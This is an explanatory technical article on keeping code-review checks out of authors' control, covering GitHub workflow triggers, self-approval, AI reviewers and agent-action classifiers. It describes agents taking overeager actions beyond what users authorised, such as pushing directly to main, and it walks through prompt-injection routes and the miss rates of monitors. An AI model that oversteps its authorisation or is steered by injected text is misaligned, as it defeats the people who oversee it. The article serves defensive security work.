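The approved tests can show that the change has not broken older features, but not that `"abcdef"[::2]` returns `"ace"`, because the contributor wrote the first test for that. A reviewer has to read the new tests to judge whether passing them shows that the new feature works. Step 2 protects the content of the approved tests but not the process that executes them, because the contributor's interpreter still runs alongside the tests and may interfere with them.

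### GitHub's restrictions of 2026

In 2026, GitHub went from warning maintainers about pwn requests to blocking common forms of them. On 18 June it released version 7 of `actions/checkout`, which will not fetch a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` workflow or in a `workflow_run` workflow triggered by a pull request. Maintainers who need the old behaviour have to add the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` setting, which GitHub named so that reviewers and scanning tools would notice it.

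The new version detects only some ways of fetching the code. A workflow can still download the pull request with an ordinary `git` command, fetch an unrelated repository that nobody has vetted, or respond to a comment instead of a pull request. Version 7 would therefore not have stopped the elementary-data attack. It also has no effect on pull requests from within the same repository.

How quickly projects received the protection depended on how they referred to the package. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* (2026) reports that GitHub also added it to supported older versions, so workflows set to use the latest release of version 4, for example, got it automatically. Workflows that name one exact release or commit did not, and their maintainers have to update them. This includes projects that name an exact commit for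 security, since doing so prevents anyone who takes over a package from changing what runs.

GitHub also introduced rules that apply before a workflow file takes effect. According to GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, administrators can specify which events may start workflows and who may trigger them, including AI assistants such as Copilot. By default, anyone with write access can start a workflow, but the new rules let a project accept code from an agent without letting the agent run workflows. The rules control only whether a run may start, so a permitted `pull_request` run still takes its workflow from the merge commit.

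Since 28 July, GitHub has also held public-repository runs that it considers potentially malicious until a collaborator with write access approves them in the browser. TechRepublic notes that GitHub has not disclosed what it looks for or how often it expects to be wrong, so it is hard to say how much protection this adds.

The broadest change is a default policy that blocks `pull_request_target` in public repositories unless a project explicitly allows it. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announced that enforcement, first planned for 2 November 2026, would begin on 2 December instead. GitHub also scheduled two trial periods of two hours each, on 9 and 16 November, during which affected workflows would fail. In late November the policy was still in *evaluate mode*, in which workflows run as before and maintainers can see which runs the policy would have stopped.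 Private repositories and GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines, are exempt.

The Python Software Foundation acted before the deadline. Fiedler set up such a policy for PyPI's GitHub organisation. In mid-November, Larson was still moving the last few repositories in Python's own organisation off the risky triggers before turning the policy on. An organisation-wide policy requires a paid GitHub plan, so projects on the free plan have to configure each repository separately.

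Blocking by default is a clear improvement for credentials, because a project now has to choose the risk rather than copy it unknowingly from an example. The effect on verdicts is less clear. GitHub advises maintainers to switch to `pull_request` where they can, which is good advice for a job that ran submitted code with secrets. But a project that used `pull_request_target` to check licence notices was running an approved check on files it only read. If it switches, the check's definition comes from the merge commit, where a contributor can delete it. Such a project would do better to allow that one workflow explicitly, which the policy permits, or to keep the check somewhere else.

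### Keeping the check in a separate place

A GitHub organisation can store a workflow in one repository and require it to pass before anyone merges a pull request in its other repositories. The organisation specifies the workflow's repository and file, and can also specify an exact commit. If ABS belonged to such an organisation, its contributors could not change the required workflow through a pull request to ABS, because the file would be in a different repository. The workflow can still use the `pull_request` trigger, so a fork's code runs without secrets. This provides the first step of the arrangement above, which neither trigger provides when the workflow is stored in ABS itself.

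Zuul, an open-source system that grew out of the OpenStack cloud project, has a similar division. Administrators classify each repository as a *config project* or an *untrusted project*. Config projects hold the central rules and the jobs that use credentials, and changes to these projects take effect only after they are merged. Untrusted projects can also define jobs, but Zuul applies proposed changes to those jobs immediately, in a restricted setting, so that the author can see whether they work. Teams therefore decide for each part of a check whether stability or quick feedback matters more.

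Jenkins, an older automation server, chooses which version of the build instructions to use based on who submitted the change. For a pull request from someone the project does not trust, it can take the instructions from the target branch and apply them to the contributor's code. Its `readTrusted` command loads other files the build depends on, and stops the build with an error if an untrusted contributor has altered them. `pull_request_target` instead uses the approved file and continues. The error lets everyone see that the submission touched the check, while an author whose edit was ignored may wonder why nothing changed.

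All three systems protect only the files that someone has thought to protect. If a required workflow calls `make test`, the commands it runs are in the Makefile of the repository being tested, which the contributor can edit. Moving the workflow elsewhere then protects only the call to `make test`, and the contributor can still change the rest of the check in the pull request. The approved workflow would need to contain the test commands or fetch them, along with the tests, from an approved version.

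GitLab, a code hosting service, runs AI agents in a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which network addresses they can reach and where they can write files. A project can extend the list of permitted addresses in a configuration file, which GitLab reads only from the default branch. If an agent edits this file on its own branch, the edit has no effect until someone merges it. But the same file can also specify the container image in which the agent runs, and GitLab decides whether the sandbox is available by looking for a certain program inside that image. GitLab acknowledges that it cannot guarantee complete isolation for projects that supply their own image, so an administrator who relies on the sandbox must also trust whoever prepares the image.

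### Changing the check itself

Running the approved version of a check causes problems when the check itself needs to change. Suppose the new slicing code needs a later version of Go than the ABS workflow specifies. If GitHub runs the approved workflow, a sound change fails because the interpreter won't compile. Running the contributor's workflow instead would let the change pass, but it would also give the contributor control of the check.

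Submitting the workflow edit in its own pull request avoids the failure but doesn't test the edit. The approved workflow builds the old code with the old version of Go and reports success. It would also report success if the pull request deleted every test, because it never runs the lines that the pull request changes. Maintainers who approve such a pull request because it passed therefore have no evidence about whether the new check works.

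The usual solution is to make the change in two stages and judge the first stage on other evidence. For ABS, the first pull request would update only the version of Go. Later versions of Go are designed to compile older programs, so the existing interpreter should still build. After a maintainer approves and merges this update, the contributor submits the slicing code in a second pull request. The updated workflow tests that code, and the second pull request cannot alter the workflow used to test it.

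Sometimes the old code fails the new check and the new code fails the old one, so neither the new code nor the new check can be merged first. This can happen when a change rewords an error message that an existing test compares letter by letter. The maintainers can first merge a temporary test that accepts both wordings, then merge the new code, and finally remove the old wording from the test. The check is slightly looser while the temporary test is in place, so it makes sense to keep that period short and to relax only that one comparison.

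In the first stage, a maintainer has to read the proposed workflow, ideally someone other than its author. A trial run can show the maintainer whether the new workflow starts and what it does. `pull_request` is the right trigger for this run because it uses the workflow from the merge commit, and it doesn't risk the project's secrets if the change comes from a fork. The result should be advisory, since the person who wrote the new check also controls the trial.

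The maintainers can learn more by running the proposed check themselves on old versions of the code whose quality they already know. It should pass the good versions and reject the bad ones. Rejecting a few bad versions proves less than one might think, though. If the check lets through a share *p* of bad versions, the probability that it rejects *n* of them in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

A check that wrongly passes 13.9% of bad versions has about a 5% chance of rejecting all 20 in a test. So a check that rejects all 20 could still have a false-pass rate of nearly 14%. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the maintainers would need to test 299 bad versions and get no false passes. They can produce that many by automatically inserting faults into good code, but such faults may be easier to catch than the mistakes people make.

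Running the old and new checks side by side for a while is often more practical. The old check still decides, and the maintainers look only at the cases where the two disagree. If the checks differ on 6 of 200 pull requests, a person can examine all 6. GitHub's evaluate mode applies this idea to a rule that affects every public repository. It shows which legitimate workflows the new rule would block, but not which attacks both rules would allow.

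Some faults appear only after the new check is in force. GitLab's configuration file is an extreme case, because GitLab ignores it until it is on the default branch, so a project can't test a new setting in place beforehand. GitLab recommends running an agent task that tries what the sandbox should prevent and prints the outcome. This test is useful because, if the sandbox can't start, the task by default runs without it and only logs a warning. Administrators can now make the task fail instead.

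The same precaution is useful for an ordinary test workflow, because people are unlikely to complain about a new check that accepts everything. After merging a change to the ABS workflow, a maintainer can open a pull request that deliberately breaks slicing and confirm that the check fails.

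## Preventing authors from approving their own changes

Running the approved version of a check protects a project only if authors can't decide by themselves what counts as approved. If the ABS contributor can approve and merge their own edit to the workflow, the edited file becomes the approved version and tests their next pull request. *Self-approval* means that an author, or something the author controls, supplies the approval that the author's change needs. It takes several forms:

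- The author approves the change directly.
- A workflow or bot that the author controls approves it with its own token.
- The author approves it from a second account.
- Someone adds commits after the approval, which then covers code the reviewer never read.
- An administrator merges the change without the required approval.

GitHub already stops authors from directly approving their own pull requests, but this matters only if the project requires approvals. According to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, a project can require a pull request for every change without requiring anyone to approve it.

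An author with write permission can also dismiss a review that blocks a merge, so GitHub lets administrators restrict dismissals to particular people or teams. A rejection on one pull request blocks any other for the same commit, so the author can't avoid it by opening a second one.

### Bots and second accounts

GitHub stops authors from approving their own pull requests by checking whether the author and the reviewer are the same account. A workflow acts through the job's token instead of the contributor's account, so a contributor with push access could get around this check by editing a workflow to approve their pull request. GitHub therefore has a separate setting for whether workflows may create and approve pull requests, and a project that relies on required approvals should keep it off.

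It is harder to stop authors from approving their own changes through a second account. A newly created account would not work, because a required approval has to come from an account with write permission. But an author may have access to an account that already has this permission, such as a release bot whose password several developers know. A reply in the forum thread *Automation to auto approve PRs blocked for cursor pull requests* explains that automations from Cursor, a code editor with AI agents, cannot approve one another's pull requests because they all use one account. If they used two accounts, GitHub would treat the accounts as different parties even if the same person had set up both.

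Administrators can reduce this risk by requiring approval from a team made up only of people. They also have to control who can add members to it.

### Commits added after approval

Suppose Ben approves Alice's slicing code, and Alice then pushes another commit. Ben's approval still counts unless the project has turned on a setting to prevent this. GitHub offers two such settings, which block different things.

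*Dismissing stale approvals* cancels Ben's approval when the changes differ from those he approved. This stops Alice from adding code that Ben hasn't read, but it doesn't stop Ben from approving his own code. If he pushes a commit to Alice's branch, he loses his approval but can approve the pull request again with his commit included. GitHub allows this because Alice opened the pull request, so it considers her the author.

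*Requiring approval of the most recent push* prevents this, because someone other than Ben then has to approve. But it leaves older approvals in place. If the project requires two approvals and Alice pushes a commit after Ben and Chloe have approved, only one of them has to review the new commit. The setting also applies only to the latest push, so a reviewer who contributed an earlier commit can still approve. GitHub presents it as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, and recommends dismissing stale approvals for teams worried about someone adding unapproved content. Using both settings covers more cases than using either alone.

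An approval can become outdated even if the head branch stays the same. To work out a pull request's changes, GitHub compares the head branch with the *merge base*, the last commit that the head and base branches have in common. If the merge base changes, the pull request's changes may differ from those the reviewer approved. GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023) announced that approvals would become stale in this case too.

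GitLab has a comparable setting. *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF, warns that without this setting an attacker could introduce dangerous code just before the merge, but rates its absence as low severity. That seems too lenient for a repository where AI agents can push commits at any time.

### Owners for the files that define the check

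An ordinary approval may come from someone who knows the slicing code well but has never read the workflow. Projects can therefore name *code owners* for particular files and require an owner's approval for any pull request that changes those files. If a file has several owners, approval from one is enough. Each file should have at least two owners, because an owner can't approve their own change.

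For ABS, the files that need owners include the workflows, the approved tests and the Makefile. The list of owners is a file in the repository, so it needs an owner too.

GitHub also has a rule for *required reviewers*, which administrators configure in the repository's settings rather than in a file. They can name up to 15 teams, choose the files each team is responsible for, and require up to 10 approvals from each. A team with zero required approvals only gets a notification, and a pattern that excludes some files can cancel an earlier pattern that included them. The rule is unavailable for repositories that belong to an individual, since these have no teams.

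Rules based on file paths are crude because they apply equally to a corrected typo and a deleted test. But they never skip a file because the change seems minor, as a reply to Reid_Greer points out in another thread on Cursor's forum, *Approval Agent won't approve Cloud Agent-created PRs*. An agent summarizing its own work can leave out a file for that reason.

### Administrators and bypass lists

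By default, administrators are exempt from branch protection rules and can merge their own changes without approval. The "Do not allow bypassing the above settings" setting removes this exemption. Rulesets, GitHub's alternative to branch protection rules, have a list of the roles, teams and apps that may bypass them. Apps on this list need particular care because anyone who controls one may be able to get around the rules.

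Some organisations don't allow exceptions. The UK Health Security Agency's standard *Branch protection rules* (2025) forbids bypassing required pull requests on GitHub and pushing directly to protected branches on GitLab.

An administrator can still edit or delete the rule. Removing the exemption is therefore better at preventing hasty or accidental merges than at stopping an administrator determined to merge something. An organisation can also set the rule for all its repositories, so that the administrator of a single repository can't change it. The drawback is that an urgent fix may have to wait for a second person.

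### Why a project needs both protections

Suppose the ABS tests let through 10% of bad changes, and a reviewer approves 30% of the bad changes that pass. If the author controls neither the tests nor the reviewer, 3% of bad changes get merged.

With an approval rule but no protected workflow, the author can delete the tests in the same pull request as a bad change. If the reviewer doesn't notice and trusts the passing check, the share of bad changes that get through rises to 30%. With a protected workflow but no approval rule, the share is 10% at first, because each pull request still runs the approved tests. But the author can then merge a workflow without tests, which lets every later bad change through.

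Reviewers still have to look for changes to the check. GitHub advises people reviewing the work of Copilot's coding agent to be especially alert to edits in the workflow directory before running any workflow on the agent's changes.

### Approving a change that an agent wrote on request

An ABS maintainer could ask Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent, to add stepped slices, then read and approve the resulting pull request. This might look like an independent review because the maintainer didn't write the code.

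When someone asks GitHub's agent for a pull request, someone else has to approve it. GitHub describes its rule as preventing the requester from approving the pull request, but in its instructions for reviewing the agent's work, it says the requester can approve but the approval won't count towards the required number. The agent can't approve or merge its own pull requests. If it runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes its work to whoever set up the automation, and that person can't approve it either.

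The maintainer decides what the agent is asked to write, so if their approval counted, they could get almost any change merged by asking an agent for it, and the agent would serve as their second account. A reasonable argument against this rule is that the maintainer may read the agent's code as critically as a colleague's, and a small team may have nobody else available to review it.

The rule also helps when everyone is honest. A maintainer who wrongly believes that a negative step in a Python slice should cause an error will ask the agent for an error, see that the interpreter returns one, and approve the change. A second person might know that the slice should run backwards. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues, which found that people involved in agents' pull requests are often steering the agent rather than independently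 reviewing its code. The paper's own survey of 239 practitioners found that reviewers were more willing to spend effort on such pull requests if, among other things, it was clear who would be responsible for the code after the merge. The person who asked for the change is well placed to take on that responsibility, but as its author rather than its reviewer.

GitHub can apply this rule to Copilot because it records who asked for the change. If another company's agent opens the pull request from its own account, the general ban on self-approval applies only to that account, and the requester's approval may count. A team can require approvals from two people, so that at least one comes from someone other than the requester.

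A reviewer can ask Copilot to fix a problem in someone else's pull request and then approve the result. This case is less clear-cut because the reviewer neither opened the pull request nor pushed the commit, but did specify part of what they are approving. If the fix is more than trivial, it would be sensible for another person to look at it.

### When an AI review counts as an approval

Administrators can now let Copilot's approval of a pull request count towards the required number of approvals, as a teammate's would. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced this option as a public preview on 1 September, and it is off by default. GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval when someone pushes new commits. Every Copilot review now also states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready, but this statement has no effect on merging.

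An AI reviewer can therefore satisfy a rule that many teams adopted to make sure a second person had read the code. For a project with a single maintainer, an AI reviewer may be the only way to get a second opinion before each merge. But the maintainer also controls the settings, so requiring the AI's approval offers little protection against a maintainer who wants to avoid review.

Administrators can limit Copilot's approvals to certain file paths. This is useful because, according to GitHub, Copilot doesn't review some types of file, including those that list a project's dependencies. If a pull request adds a malicious dependency along with harmless code, an approval based on the code alone should not be enough to merge it. Copilot also reads its review instructions from the head branch, so the author of a pull request can edit them. ABS might therefore accept Copilot's approval for its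 documentation and require a person's approval for everything else.

GitHub's description of the feature leaves unclear whether Copilot may supply the required approval for a pull request that Copilot cloud agent wrote. GitHub does say that a person must review and merge the agent's drafts. Copilot code review also checks the agent's work by default before the agent finishes a pull request, and in August GitHub (2026) extended automatic reviews to pull requests by bots. Cursor has gone further. After Reid_Greer reported that Cursor's approval agent was refusing pull requests from its coding agent, a reply announced a change intended to let such pull requests through if Cursor's automated review had found no problems.

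### How often AI products review their own work

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, measured how common this arrangement is. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for text and account names that identify particular AI products. They found 2,830,284 pull requests written by agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) received at least one AI review. The product that wrote the pull request also reviewed it in 208,145 cases, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that received both kinds of review.

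| Product that wrote the pull request | Reviewed by the same product | Reviewed by another product | Same-product share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 166,442 | 7,515 | 95.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 37,247 | 31,601 | 54.1% |
| Devin | 3,811 | 1,171 | 76.5% |
| Cursor | 0 | 2,309 | 0.0% |
| Claude Code | 10 | 2,042 | 0.5% |
| Amazon Q | 535 | 48 | 91.8% |

Copilot accounts for 80% of the same-product reviews, so the overall total reflects Copilot more than AI agents in general. The differences between products may also come from their design, since a company that sells both an agent and a reviewer can connect the two. These differences aren't evidence that Claude Code's users care more about independence than Copilot's users do.

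The practice is recent. In the study, the number of pull requests with a same-product review rose from 40 in the first quarter of 2025 to 57,080 by the third quarter, and the number with a review by another product rose from 57 to 25,492.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found no sign that products comment less on their own pull requests, as they might if they reviewed their own work leniently. Copilot left an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on others'. Devin and Amazon Q also commented more on their own, while Codex showed almost no difference. However, a small number of heavily discussed pull requests produced most of the gap, and the two groups may have differed in size and difficulty. The number of comments also doesn't show whether a review found the important errors.

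The study identified products, not the models behind them. Two products may use the same model, and one product may use several, so a review by a different product may still come from the same model. The data also excluded human reviews, so some of the 248,641 pull requests probably had a human reviewer too. The counts are lower bounds, because agents don't always leave identifiable text.

Copilot's 166,442 same-product reviews were not self-approvals, because before GitHub introduced the option in September 2026, Copilot left only comments, which never counted towards required approvals. Similar reviews could now count in projects that turn the option on, if GitHub accepts Copilot's approval of its own agent's work.

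## What an AI reviewer may read from the submission

Once an AI reviewer's approval counts towards a merge, an author who can sway the reviewer no longer needs a second account to add an approval. Persuasive comments in the code don't affect a test script, but an AI reviewer has to read them, and a language model cannot reliably tell instructions it should follow from text it should only examine. *Prompt injection* occurs when a model follows an instruction in material it was only meant to read.

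An AI reviewer has three kinds of input, which need different treatment:

- *Instructions and settings* determine what the reviewer looks for and which tools it can use. The project should supply them.
- *The material under review* is the code, or the action an agent proposes to take. Only the author can supply it, and the reviewer has to read it.
- *The author's explanations* include a pull request's description and an agent's account of what it is doing. They may help the reviewer, but they are not what it is judging.

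### Instructions and settings

Claude Code Action runs Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, inside GitHub workflows, for example to review pull requests. In older versions, a pull request could supply some of the reviewer's settings. NVD's *CVE-2026-47751 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, explains that the action copied the pull request's head branch and read the `.mcp.json` file from it. This file lists *MCP servers*, programs that give a model extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. The action enabled every server on the list, so a contributor could make it run a program of their choice on a machine that held the workflow's secrets.

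The action started the servers without asking for approval, so a more sceptical model would have been just as exposed. Version 1.0.74 fixed the flaw by restoring `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` settings directory from the base branch before Claude Code starts. This follows the principle that a check, including the reviewer's settings, should run from its approved version.

According to *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the security company Tenable reported this flaw to Anthropic on 12 February 2026, and an automated reply the next day classed it as a configuration issue rather than a product flaw. Anthropic reopened the report that same day, later rated the flaw as medium severity, and confirmed a fix on 24 March. Tenable lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version, so a project that names an exact version would be safest with that one or a later one. The public advisory,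 OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), states that an attack also required a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the action on the pull request.

Even with the fix, a pull request against an old release branch may bring back that branch's outdated settings. GitHub closed this gap for `pull_request_target` in December 2025.

Anthropic's current documentation, *Claude Code GitHub Actions*, describes further limits. By default, only users with write access can trigger the action on a pull request, and a bot can't trigger it unless the project lists that bot. The example review workflow loads its review procedure from a plugin that Anthropic publishes, so the procedure is outside the repository under review. But the prompt is in the workflow file, which an author with push access can still edit because the workflow uses the `pull_request` trigger. Anthropic also recommends keeping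 review criteria in a `CLAUDE.md` file in the repository. NVD's account of the fix doesn't mention this file, so a project that relies on it should check which branch the reviewer reads it from.

#### Copilot's instructions come from the head branch

In July 2026, GitHub made the opposite choice and switched Copilot code review from reading a project's custom instructions in the base branch to reading them in the head branch. The change covers the general instruction file, path-specific instructions, `AGENTS.md` and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. GitHub made the change so that developers could test new instructions in a feature branch before merging them. Its documentation still described this behaviour in September.

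Instructions for an AI reviewer written in ordinary language need even more testing than a workflow does. GitHub warns that Copilot may not follow every instruction and may overlook some in a long file, so it advises teams to add a few at a time and test them on real pull requests.

If an AI reviewer takes its instructions from the submission, a contributor can rewrite the instructions for reviewing their own change. One of GitHub's sample instructions has Copilot focus on readability and avoid a certain confusing construction. If the ABS contributor added that line to a pull request with faulty slicing code, it might draw the review away from correctness, and a maintainer would have no reason to find it suspicious because it is reasonable guidance for a project. Copilot might still report the fault, so it is hard to say how much difference the line would make.

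When Copilot could only comment, the worst result was an unhelpful review. A bad review can do more harm now that GitHub lets administrators count Copilot's approval towards the required number of approvals. ABS could leave the instruction files out of the paths Copilot may approve and give them a code owner, so that a person has to approve any change to them. It would be better to run two reviews whenever the instructions change. The review that counts would use the approved instructions, and an advisory one would use the proposed version.

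GitHub is stricter about settings that give tools to Copilot. The MCP servers for a Copilot review come from the repository's settings, which a pull request can't edit, and the review runs behind a firewall by default. Reviews on self-hosted runners, the machines that some organisations provide for their own workflows, run without the firewall because it doesn't work there.

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that can also review and approve pull requests, lets projects add review rules in their own file. If that file has the same name as the built-in review procedure, the built-in one takes precedence. A project's file can therefore add to the standard review but can't replace it, either by accident or on purpose.

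### The material under review

The reviewer has to read the submission, and removing the parts most likely to contain an instruction would also remove things it should check. A code comment that misdescribes the slicing function is itself a fault. The new documentation page on slices and the strings in the tests are entirely text, so removing text would remove them completely.

A project could strip hidden text from descriptions and issues before the review with little loss, or at least show it to the maintainer. Microsoft's threat researchers found attempts at prompt injection in public repositories that used comments a browser doesn't display. A maintainer reading the page would not have seen these comments, but they would have been in the raw text given to a model. Stripping hidden text would not remove instructions written in visible text.

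Microsoft also recommends that the reviewer's instructions limit it to one task, name each source the author can write to (such as descriptions, comments and file contents), and state that everything in those sources is data, not instructions. Microsoft regards this as one layer of defense among several and says it makes the model more predictable and stops simple attacks. The model still has to apply the rule correctly to text written to make it fail.

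A reviewer may need to see more than the changed lines, even though showing it only those might seem safest. If it sees only a new slicing function, for example, it may not notice that the function breaks a caller elsewhere in the interpreter. When OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex, it found that access to the whole repository and the ability to run code improved both recall (the share of real faults the reviewer finds) and precision (the share of its reported faults that are real).

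Much of this extra context doesn't have to come from the contributor. The reviewer can read the rest of ABS from the base branch, along with the issue in which a maintainer described the feature, and neither gives the contributor any more control. Running the submitted code is riskier, so it needs a machine without credentials, like the one used for the tests.

### The author's explanations

A pull request's description often contains information the reviewer needs, such as whether a negative step should run backwards. It may also contain claims the reviewer should verify, such as that the existing tests already cover this case. Even an honest contributor can mislead a reviewer by getting such a claim wrong.

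When an author replies to one of Copilot's review comments, people can see the reply but Copilot can't, so the author can't use replies to get Copilot to withdraw a finding. However, according to GitHub, Copilot is more likely to consult an item such as an issue or an incident report if the pull request description refers to it and a configured MCP server can supply it.

Anthropic has gone further in *auto mode*, a setting of Claude Code in which a model reviews the agent's actions, such as shell commands, and decides whether they may go ahead. When Anthropic introduced auto mode, Claude Code by default asked the user before it ran commands or changed files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention over time.

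In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without further review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which in the original version ran on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the exact commands and requests the agent wants to execute. Claude Code removes two things from the record first:

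- It removes the agent's own prose, because an agent could argue that an action is safe or that the user has implicitly approved it.
- It removes the results of earlier tool calls, because files and web pages are where injected instructions usually enter.

Suppose a user asks the agent to add slices to ABS. The agent finishes the code, writes that the user evidently wants it released, and tries to push it directly to the main branch. The classifier receives the user's request and the push command, but not the agent's claim that the user wants a release. Its default rules treat a direct push to the main branch as bypassing review.

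Hiding earlier results from the classifier works because an action is often objectionable regardless of what led to it. If the agent tries to send passwords to an outside address because of text on a web page, the classifier can reject the transfer without reading the page.

#### Results in March 2026

The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reconsiders the blocked actions with written reasoning. Anthropic tested both stages on its employees' ordinary tool calls, real *overeager* actions (where the agent went beyond what the user authorised), and artificial attempts to send data out.

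| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data transfers missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode practical by reducing wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to about 40 in 10,000. But it more than doubles the miss rate in both of the other tests. The 17% figure represents about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

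Anthropic's comparisons suggest that withholding information from the classifier doesn't explain its misses. The classifier did worse on the overeager actions when Anthropic restored the agent's prose and the tool results to its input. It missed the fewest with tool calls alone, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated the user's words as authorising more than they did. For example, a request to clean up a pull request does not authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history.

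Because the classifier doesn't see query results, if the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up. When one agent delegates work to a second, its instruction also takes the place of the user's message in the second agent's record, so anything in that instruction looks authorised. Claude Code therefore also runs the classifier when the first agent delegates the work, while the record still shows who asked for it, and again when the second agent returns its results.

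According to the independent guide claudefa.st, the classifier also receives the contents of `CLAUDE.md`, though Anthropic's description of its inputs doesn't mention this file. If the guide is right, anyone who can edit `CLAUDE.md` can influence the classifier's decisions, so the file needs the same protection as a reviewer's other instructions.

#### Newer results

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that more context had improved auto mode's classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then hardened the classifier, mainly by giving it facts about the environment, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the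 old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

These facts differ from the context that had made the classifier worse. The software can look up whether a repository is public, whereas the agent's prose gives the agent's own view. So the classifier can still have plenty of information without seeing the agent's explanations, as long as the information comes from a source other than the agent.

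Anthropic also compared the classifier with people. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might take more care with their own systems. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

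### Codex's reviewer agent

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature that gives its reviewer more to read. Codex works in a sandbox and must request approval for anything beyond the sandbox's limits. With *Auto-review* turned on, the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, argue for a separate agent because the main one is optimised to finish the task and may treat an approval as another obstacle. A separate agent may also avoid self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to judge an action more leniently when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

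OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what the reviewer typically receives, which differs from auto mode in two important respects.

| Input | Auto mode's classifier | Codex's reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's tool calls | Yes | Relevant ones |
| Agent's visible messages | No | Yes |
| Results of tool calls | No | Relevant ones |
| Agent's hidden reasoning | No | No |
| Information from elsewhere | Facts about the repository, such as its git status | Its own read-only checks, which it rarely makes |

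Codex's reviewer can therefore see where a job's name came from, which auto mode's classifier can't. The tradeoff is that text from a web page and the agent's arguments can reach the reviewer directly.

Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had also approved in a sample of real internal traffic. In tests on synthetic cases, it rejected 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection. The prompt injection cases involved running remote code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When destructive deletions and data tampering are included, the rejection rate falls to 90.2%, mostly because the reviewer allowed actions it rated as not serious enough to reject, and the researchers often agreed. These figures don't show which product's reviewer misses less, because Anthropic tested on overeager actions from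 real sessions while OpenAI used synthetic ones.

Trajectory Labs, a company commissioned by Anthropic, made the only direct comparison of Claude's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review. It ran each of 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

This comparison is weaker evidence about the two reviewers than it seems, because the agents also differed. Without a reviewer, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review prevented about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test is better evidence for using a separate reviewer than for withholding tool results from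 it. OpenAI had also released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

### What limited permissions contain

Neither design removes the risk from injected text. Trębacz and colleagues say testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Auto mode's classifier never receives the web page that misled an agent, but it does receive the command the agent then wrote. Anthropic therefore has a separate program scan tool results and warn the agent about suspicious text. An attack then has to get past the scan, mislead the agent, and produce an action that looks safe and authorised.

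An agent can also try again after a rejection, using the reason that both products return. If each of three different attempts had an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance of at least one being approved would be about 27%. Both products limit retries. After three rejections in a row, auto mode hands control back to the user and Codex stops the agent's current turn. Each also limits the total number of rejections.

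Since a reviewer may be misled, its permissions determine how much harm can follow. Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which an AI workflow should never combine all three of these:

- reading untrusted input
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
- the ability to change something or communicate with the outside

An AI that reviews strangers' pull requests always reads untrusted input. If it also posts comments, it should have no access to secrets, since it could publish them there.

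The reviewer needs at least one secret, the key for the service that runs its model. Microsoft found that Claude Code Action could isolate the agent's shell commands from this key, but that the file-reading tool ran outside that isolation and could reach the key. Anthropic fixed this in May 2026 by blocking the tool's access to the sensitive files. OpenHands passes the key to the program that calls the model and keeps it out of the environment where the agent runs commands. A project can also give each workflow its own key with a spending limit, so that a leak costs less and is easier to trace.

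Fixed rules help because they don't depend on a model's judgment, which text can mislead. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that Claude Code applies a user's rules for blocking an action before it consults the classifier. If ABS's maintainers forbid the agent to publish releases, for example, the rule blocks a release before a misled classifier could allow it.

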